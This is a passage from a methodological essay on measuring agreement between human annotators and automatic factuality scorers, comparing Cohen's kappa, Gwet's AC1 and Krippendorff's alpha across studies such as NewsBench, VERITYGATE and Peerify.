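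Kappa's defenders reply that it was designed to measure something else. Erdmann and colleagues suggest reading it as a measure of reliability, the share of the variation in the labels that comes from real differences between the items. Two annotators with 95% accuracy have a 0.095 chance of disagreeing on a claim in all three sets above. If each instead labels a separate claim picked at random, the chance that their labels differ is 0.50 when half the claims are true but only 0.142 when 97% are. Dividing the first number by the second and subtracting from 1 gives 0.81 and 0.33, the same kappas as before. On this reading, kappa is low because the claims hardly differ, so most of the variation in the labels is error. A study of such claims therefore shows little about whether the annotators can recognise a false one.

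In *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) point out that 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two independent raters with the same label frequencies will *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. Expected disagreement shrinks as one label becomes rarer, so AC1 rises where high agreement is easiest to get. In their most extreme example, two raters each call 90% of items positive but never call the same item negative. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible with those shares. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

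Raters who ignore the items can also score well. Bland describes two observers whose answers are independent but who still agree on 68% of cases. Their kappa is 0, their prevalence-adjusted kappa is 0.36 and their AC1 is 0.53. In the citation study, a program that approved all 300 citations unread would have agreed with AttrScore on 95.7% of them. Its AC1 with AttrScore would have been 0.95, higher than GPT-4o's 0.91.

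There is also a case for AC1. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet coauthored, favours it based on interviews that nine clinicians held with 67 patients to diagnose personality disorders. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Gwet attributes the paradox to kappa's estimate of chance agreement, which can approach 1 even though raters seldom guess on most items. Menzner and Leidner also cite simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa did.

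AC1's steadiness is a drawback when the errors matter most. If GPT-4o had accepted one of the five citations that both verifiers flagged, they would have shared only four flags, but AC1 would have stayed at 0.91. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could be useful with its own scale, but they object to applying Landis and Koch's labels to it, because it is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot. They describe the pressure on researchers to switch from kappa to AC1 as "whitewashing the deficits" of poor assessment rules.

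The defenders of kappa have the better argument for the citation study. Readers of a citation checker mostly want to know whether its flags are right, and a kappa of 0.26 is a more useful warning about that than an AC1 of 0.91. Goo and colleagues call kappa "depressed" by the high share of supported citations, but they base their conclusion on agreement about flags, not on AC1. Researchers can calculate several coefficients without harm if they choose the main one in advance, as Menzner and Leidner recommend. Otherwise, it is tempting to report whichever figure looks best.

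### What to report when errors are rare

No single coefficient shows whether the scorer misses false claims or rejects too many true ones. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends class-specific agreement, which is a good choice when neither rater has more authority, such as with two annotators or two verifiers. But it isn't adjusted for chance, and it also depends on the share of false claims. A scorer that rejected half of all claims at random would reach 0.50 on false claims in the first set above but less than 0.06 in the third.

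When the human labels are reliable enough to serve as the standard, Erdmann and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each true class instead of kappa. For a factuality scorer, these are the share of true claims it accepts and the share of false claims it catches. A reader who has to act on the scorer's warnings also needs the share of rejected claims that are false. In the set with 97% true claims, the scorer catches 90% of the false ones, but 78% of the claims it rejects are true. Readers can calculate all of these figures, and kappa, from the four counts of the two-by-two table if they also know the share of errors in the text and how the sample was drawn.

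Each rate needs its own confidence interval, because even a large sample can contain very few errors. A random sample of 300 claims with 3% errors has about nine false claims. If the scorer catches eight of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 98%. A random sample would need more than 3,000 claims to include 100 false ones.

Adding artificial errors takes less work but can give misleading results. Goo and colleagues set a flagging threshold for AttrScore using claims they had paired with unrelated passages from the same paper. The threshold caught 90% of these mismatches, but only 37% of the 71 SciFact claims that people had labelled unsupported, where the passage was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. Catching 90% of those required a stricter threshold, at which AttrScore would have flagged about 46% of the citations in the systems' answers.

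Human labelling could start with the 300 citations, which are a manageable number. Labelling the 28 that AttrScore, GPT-4o or both flagged would show which verifier's flags are right more often. Finding the errors that both verifiers missed would take more work, because they could be anywhere among the other 272. Even if people checked 60 of those at random and found every one supported, about a dozen unsupported citations could remain among the rest.

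## NewsBench and VERITYGATE: when the human reviewers disagree

Human labels are most useful for checking a scorer when people largely agree on them, but in two studies the reviewers did not. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experts checked claims from chatbots' answers about politics and current events, and their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.39. In *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026), three people checked the verdicts of a rule-based program. They agreed moderately with each other, but the kappa between their majority verdict and the program was 0.02.

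### How many states are "most states"?

NewsBench extracts claims from an answer, and an AI judge with web access checks each one. At least two specialists with fact-checking experience labelled each claim in a test set of about 300, using whatever sources they could find. They marked a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and marked all other claims "true", including ambiguous ones. VeriScore, by contrast, counts unconfirmed claims as unsupported. When the specialists disagreed, a senior expert chose the final label.

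The alpha of 0.39 has a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.51. If each specialist called about a quarter of the claims false, that alpha corresponds to agreement on roughly 78% of the claims. Wilde and colleagues conclude from the specialists' recorded reasons that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the rule, not about the facts. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. If 110 of the 193 member states had said so, two specialists could read the evidence correctly and still disagree, because one might accept 57% as "most" while the other expects a clearer majority.

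Experts in the same project agreed much more on other questions. Alpha was 0.83 for sorting cited sources into six types and 0.72 for judging whether an answer was politically neutral. For neutrality, which sounds more subjective than truth, the experts used a flowchart of named rules and examples. For source types, alpha on the development set rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the guidelines were revised. These results suggest that the lower agreement on factuality came more from the rule than from the experts, although the teams may have differed between tasks.

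The AI judge, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, reached a macro-F1 of 0.69 against the final labels. The published precision, recall and F1 figures fit a table close to this one:

| | Judge: true | Judge: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts: true** | 166 | 62 | 228 |
| **Experts: false** | 17 | 55 | 72 |
| **Total** | 183 | 117 | 300 |

Observed agreement is 74% and kappa is about 0.41. The judge errs mainly by rejecting too many claims, since the experts had accepted more than half of those it flagged as false.

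Wilde and colleagues then had a senior fact-checker review over 200 such flags. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was genuinely ambiguous and had an identifiable problem. For example, one claim said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. The review shows that the experts' labels contain errors, but it probably overstates the judge's accuracy. NewsBench counts ambiguous claims as true, so flagging one is a mistake even when the flag is defensible. A fair review would also have covered claims that the judge accepted.

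The test claims were also unusually hard. In the test set, the judge rejected about 27% of the claims that experts accepted, but when it scored four chatbots on the full benchmark, it rejected only 0.85% to 4.3% of all their claims. The experts' alpha and the judge's kappa therefore don't measure agreement on ordinary claims in AI-written news.

### Reading the sentence or checking the form

VERITYGATE checks explanations of credit card recommendations. An optimisation program picks the cards, and a language model explains the choice. For each claim, the model fills in a form listing the evidence records, names and numbers it used. The verifier compares each entry on the form character by character with lists of allowed entries, and never reads the claim's text.

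Gupta's three raters, who had computer science backgrounds, did read the text. They saw 25 claims, each with a box of allowed names and numbers, and judged whether the claim mentioned only those. The verifier had accepted 10 of the claims and rejected 15. The raters had one page of instructions with five worked examples and were told to trust their first reading. They could also answer "unclear", but Gupta dropped those votes.

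Fleiss' kappa between the raters was 0.48, on the 21 claims where all three gave a verdict. For the majority verdict and the verifier, only one table fits the published figures:

| | Verifier: accepted | Verifier: rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority: accepted** | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| **Majority: rejected** | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| **Total** | 9 | 15 | 24 |

The majority accepted 56% of the claims that the verifier accepted and 53% of those it rejected, so the two sets of verdicts were almost unrelated.

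The verifier rejected four claims that all three raters had accepted, mostly because of number formats. In one, the sentence gave the correct amount, $6000.00, but the model had written 6000.0 on the form and the list had 6000.00. All three raters rejected a fifth claim because the sentence mentioned "general purchases", which wasn't in the box. The model had left the form blank, so the verifier had nothing to reject.

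Gupta attributes most of the gap to these five claims, but the table contains 12 disagreements. The raters weren't unanimous on the other seven, and some of those may come from the instructions. Raters had to be literal but also accept a paraphrased name if it clearly matched, as "Capital One Savor" matches the code "cap1-savor".

Even so, if the verifier had given the raters' answer on the five claims, agreement would have risen from 12 to 17 of 24 and kappa from 0.02 to 0.42, close to the raters' agreement with each other. This estimate is optimistic because it corrects only claims already known to be in dispute. With only 24 claims, the 95% interval for the original kappa of 0.02 is also wide, from about −0.37 to 0.41.

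Gupta sees the raters' disagreements as a reason to use mechanical checks, since the verifier always gives the same answer to the same input. But the verifier also rejects 6000.0 every time. That rejection is useful to a developer who needs correctly completed forms, but it misleads a customer who wants to know whether the amount is right.

### Two studies with high agreement

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) collected claims that reviewers had made about papers submitted to two AI conferences, such as the claim that a paper had no ablation study (a test that removes parts of a system). Two trained annotators labelled 300 claims as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. Their kappa was about 0.96, meaning they differed on only about nine claims, which they settled by discussion. The automatic labels matched the resulting consensus on 90.3%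 of the claims, with a kappa of 0.87.

Two language models labelled all 800 claims in the benchmark, and a person chose the final label for the 40% on which the models disagreed. The kappa of 0.87 therefore partly measures how well one person agrees with two other people.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues made one set of labels from the authors' replies to the reviewer and another from the manuscript. They present the comparison with people as a test of the manuscript-based labels, but it must have used the reply-based ones. Of the 300 automatic labels in the comparison, 117 are "partially supported", while the manuscript-based set has only 93 such labels among all 800 claims.

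For the same 800 claims, the reply-based and manuscript-based labels agree only 21.9% of the time, a kappa of about 0.02. An author may concede part of a criticism in a reply even though the manuscript doesn't settle the matter. So the high kappa supports the labels only as a record of how authors responded, not of what the papers contain. When five language models checked the claims against the full manuscripts, none matched the human labels on more than 38% of them. Some of those mismatches probably occurred because the models were judging the manuscripts rather than the authors' replies.

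*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower task. Each item paired one claim from a human-written image description with a model-written caption, and annotators decided whether the caption supported the claim, contradicted it or omitted it. On 347 items, kappa was 0.94 between the annotators and 0.89 to 0.92 between their majority label and each of three AI judges. The annotators were the paper's authors, who knew exactly what the labels meant.

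These labels show whether two texts match, not whether the caption is true of the image. Hu and colleagues tested that separately by having two volunteers look at the images. The volunteers confirmed 142 of 150 claims that the judge had marked supported, and found that 139 of 150 sentences marked contradicted did conflict with the image. Kappa between the volunteers was 0.88 for the supported claims and 0.87 for the contradicted sentences. Comparing the texts was therefore a good substitute for checking the image, unlike the easier question in Peerify.

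| | NewsBench | VERITYGATE | Peerify | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | about 300 | 25 | 300 | 347 |
| Labels | 2 | 2, plus "unclear" | 4 | 3 |
| Evidence | open web | a box of names and numbers | probably the authors' replies | one caption |
| People | fact-checking specialists | three outside raters | two trained annotators | the paper's authors |
| Preparation | guidelines revised over several rounds | one page, five examples | guidelines and a practice round | had designed the task |
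| Settling disagreements | senior expert | majority | discussion | majority |
| Human–human agreement | α 0.39 | κ 0.48 | κ 0.96 | κ 0.94 |
| Automatic labels and people | κ about 0.41 | κ 0.02 | κ 0.87 | κ 0.89–0.92 |

The two studies with the most labels had the highest agreement, even though more labels usually make agreement harder. Discussion doesn't explain the 0.96 agreement either, because it only settled the disagreements that remained. Limited evidence probably helped, since the caption annotators had one short text to read while the NewsBench specialists had the whole web. But limited evidence isn't enough to ensure high agreement, because VERITYGATE's raters had the least evidence of all. The four studies differ in nearly everything, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

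### A reference point, not an upper limit

*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, uses agreement between human annotators as the standard for its AI judge. Two annotators and the judge labelled the same 741 facts. On whether a summary was complete, the judge's kappas with the two annotators were 0.76 and 0.71, within the human range. On two other questions, they were between 0.57 and 0.63, below that range. The comparison is sound because it measures the judge's agreement with each annotator separately on the same items.

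Many researchers go further and treat human agreement as a ceiling that no program can exceed, as Hu and colleagues do with their 0.94. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for evidence for this belief. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) report in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* that Boguslav and Cohen found none, but did find 20 programs that had exceeded the supposed limit.

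A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and each annotator labels 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the claims, and kappa is 0.36. A majority of three annotators is right 89.6% of the time. A scorer whose errors are also independent would get these kappas:

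| Scorer's accuracy | κ with one annotator | κ with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, same as an annotator | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.79 |

A scorer that is more accurate than the annotators agrees with each of them more than they agree with each other, because it makes fewer mistakes than another annotator would. Richie and colleagues found the same result in simulations. When they trained a model on the labels of two inconsistent annotators, its average kappa with them was about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the annotators. The model had learned the pattern in their labels without copying the noise. It also agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other in many simulations where they had different thresholds, but not when it lacked too much of the information they used.

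The last column of the table shows that pooled labels can make a scorer look better than a human annotator. A scorer that is no better than a single annotator gets 0.48 with the majority, well above the 0.36 between two annotators, because the majority is a more accurate standard. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), the best language model matched labels that people had settled by discussion 79.9% of the time, while people labelling independently matched each other 79.2% of the time. The model passed the supposed ceiling of human agreement, but that doesn't show it was better than a person.

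Pooled labels need a different yardstick, namely one person's agreement with the pool. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates this by repeatedly sampling single human responses and comparing them with the pooled ones, and warns that models may still exceed the result. If the sampled person also contributed to the pool, the yardstick is slightly too high. (The VeriScore audit's consensus labels had the same problem in an extreme form.)

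In NewsBench, the judge's kappa of about 0.41 measures its agreement with the final labels, while the experts' alpha of 0.39 measures their agreement with each other, so the two can't be compared directly. If two specialists labelled each claim, both match the final label on the 78% of claims where they agreed. On the other 22%, the senior expert sided with one of them. On average, then, a specialist matches the final labels on about 89% of claims, compared with the judge's 74%. The fair comparison would be with a specialist who hadn't helped to create those labels, and who would probably score lower than 89%.

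Agreement with imperfect labels can even be a lower limit on a scorer's accuracy, as *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves under one condition. If the human label is wrong, the scorer must be more likely to give the right label than to repeat the wrong one. Both quantities include the cases where the scorer and the human are right, so subtracting one from the other leaves

accuracy − agreement = P(human wrong) × [P(scorer right | human wrong) − P(scorer repeats the error | human wrong)]

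The right-hand side can't be negative if the condition holds. The condition fails if the scorer and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes. The proof also assumes that every claim has a correct label, which is doubtful for a claim about "most states".

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) takes the strictest view of low human agreement. Two human readers of its items had a kappa of 0.17, and it concludes that no judge, human or model, can be validated against such labels. Two leading AI models had a much higher kappa of 0.60, but they could share the same misunderstanding. The paper's conclusion is right if the readers have no common definition, but if they share one and only make random mistakes, more readers per item would produce a usable standard.

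### Careless raters, a vague rule or two questions

Kappa alone can't show which of these problems a study has. The individual labels often can:

| | Careless raters | Vague rule | Two different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the disagreements are | on all kinds of claims, including clear ones | on borderline claims, such as those with "most" | on claims with some common feature, such as a number format |
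| Direction | both ways | mostly one way if one rater is stricter | usually one way for each feature |
| Same rater, weeks later | changes some clear labels | keeps them if the personal threshold is stable, otherwise changes borderline ones | keeps them |
| What raises agreement | more care or more raters | a more exact rule | giving both the same question |

The direction of disagreements is the easiest sign to check. In a second study, Gupta's three raters judged 25 claims that VERITYGATE had rejected for citing the wrong type of evidence. Two raters each disagreed with the verifier on only one or two claims, while the third disagreed on 7 of 24. The third rater consistently accepted a record of final totals as evidence for a comparison between cards, so the disagreements reflected a looser standard, not carelessness. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.19, partly because most of the labels were the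 same.

AI judges can also have their own thresholds. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 of 102 claims that an annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

When there are more than two labels, merging neighbouring ones can reveal a vague boundary between them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified what chatbots do with a claim when a user objects. Two experts had a kappa of 0.54, which rose to 0.67 when "maintained" was merged with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced". They mostly agreed on whether the chatbot had given up the claim but differed on how much it had revised it. The AI judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52 on the original labels, close to the 0.54 between the two experts. NewsBench has only two labels, so this check isn't possible, but its experts could have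 used a scale from "clearly true" to "clearly false".

Having reviewers label the same items again helps separate stable differences in threshold from guesses. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman describe metaphor annotators who withdrew some of their own labels when asked again four to eight weeks later. They model labels on these hard items as coin flips and assume that people always agree on the easy ones. If both labels are equally common, kappa then estimates the share of easy items. At a kappa of 0.8, two annotators of 1,000 items would agree on 800 easy ones and, by luck, on half of the 200 hard ones. About 11% of the labels they agree on would be guesses. A third annotator would halve the lucky matches and reduce the share of guesses among unanimous labels to about 6%.

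The type of human error also affects how good a scorer looks. Random mistakes usually make the scorer look worse than it is, because it doesn't repeat them. But if an annotator and the scorer both overuse the same label, they match on claims that both get wrong, which makes the scorer look better. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman credit this observation to Reidsma and Carletta.

A small test could check directly whether the NewsBench specialists disagreed because they had different thresholds for "most". The same specialists could label about 100 of the claims again some weeks later, half under the old rule and half under a new one that defines "most" as more than 50%. If different thresholds caused the disagreements, each specialist should mostly repeat their earlier labels under the old rule, and agreement between specialists should rise only under the new one. Counting disagreements by cause,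 as FActScore did, would show how many a more exact rule could remove.
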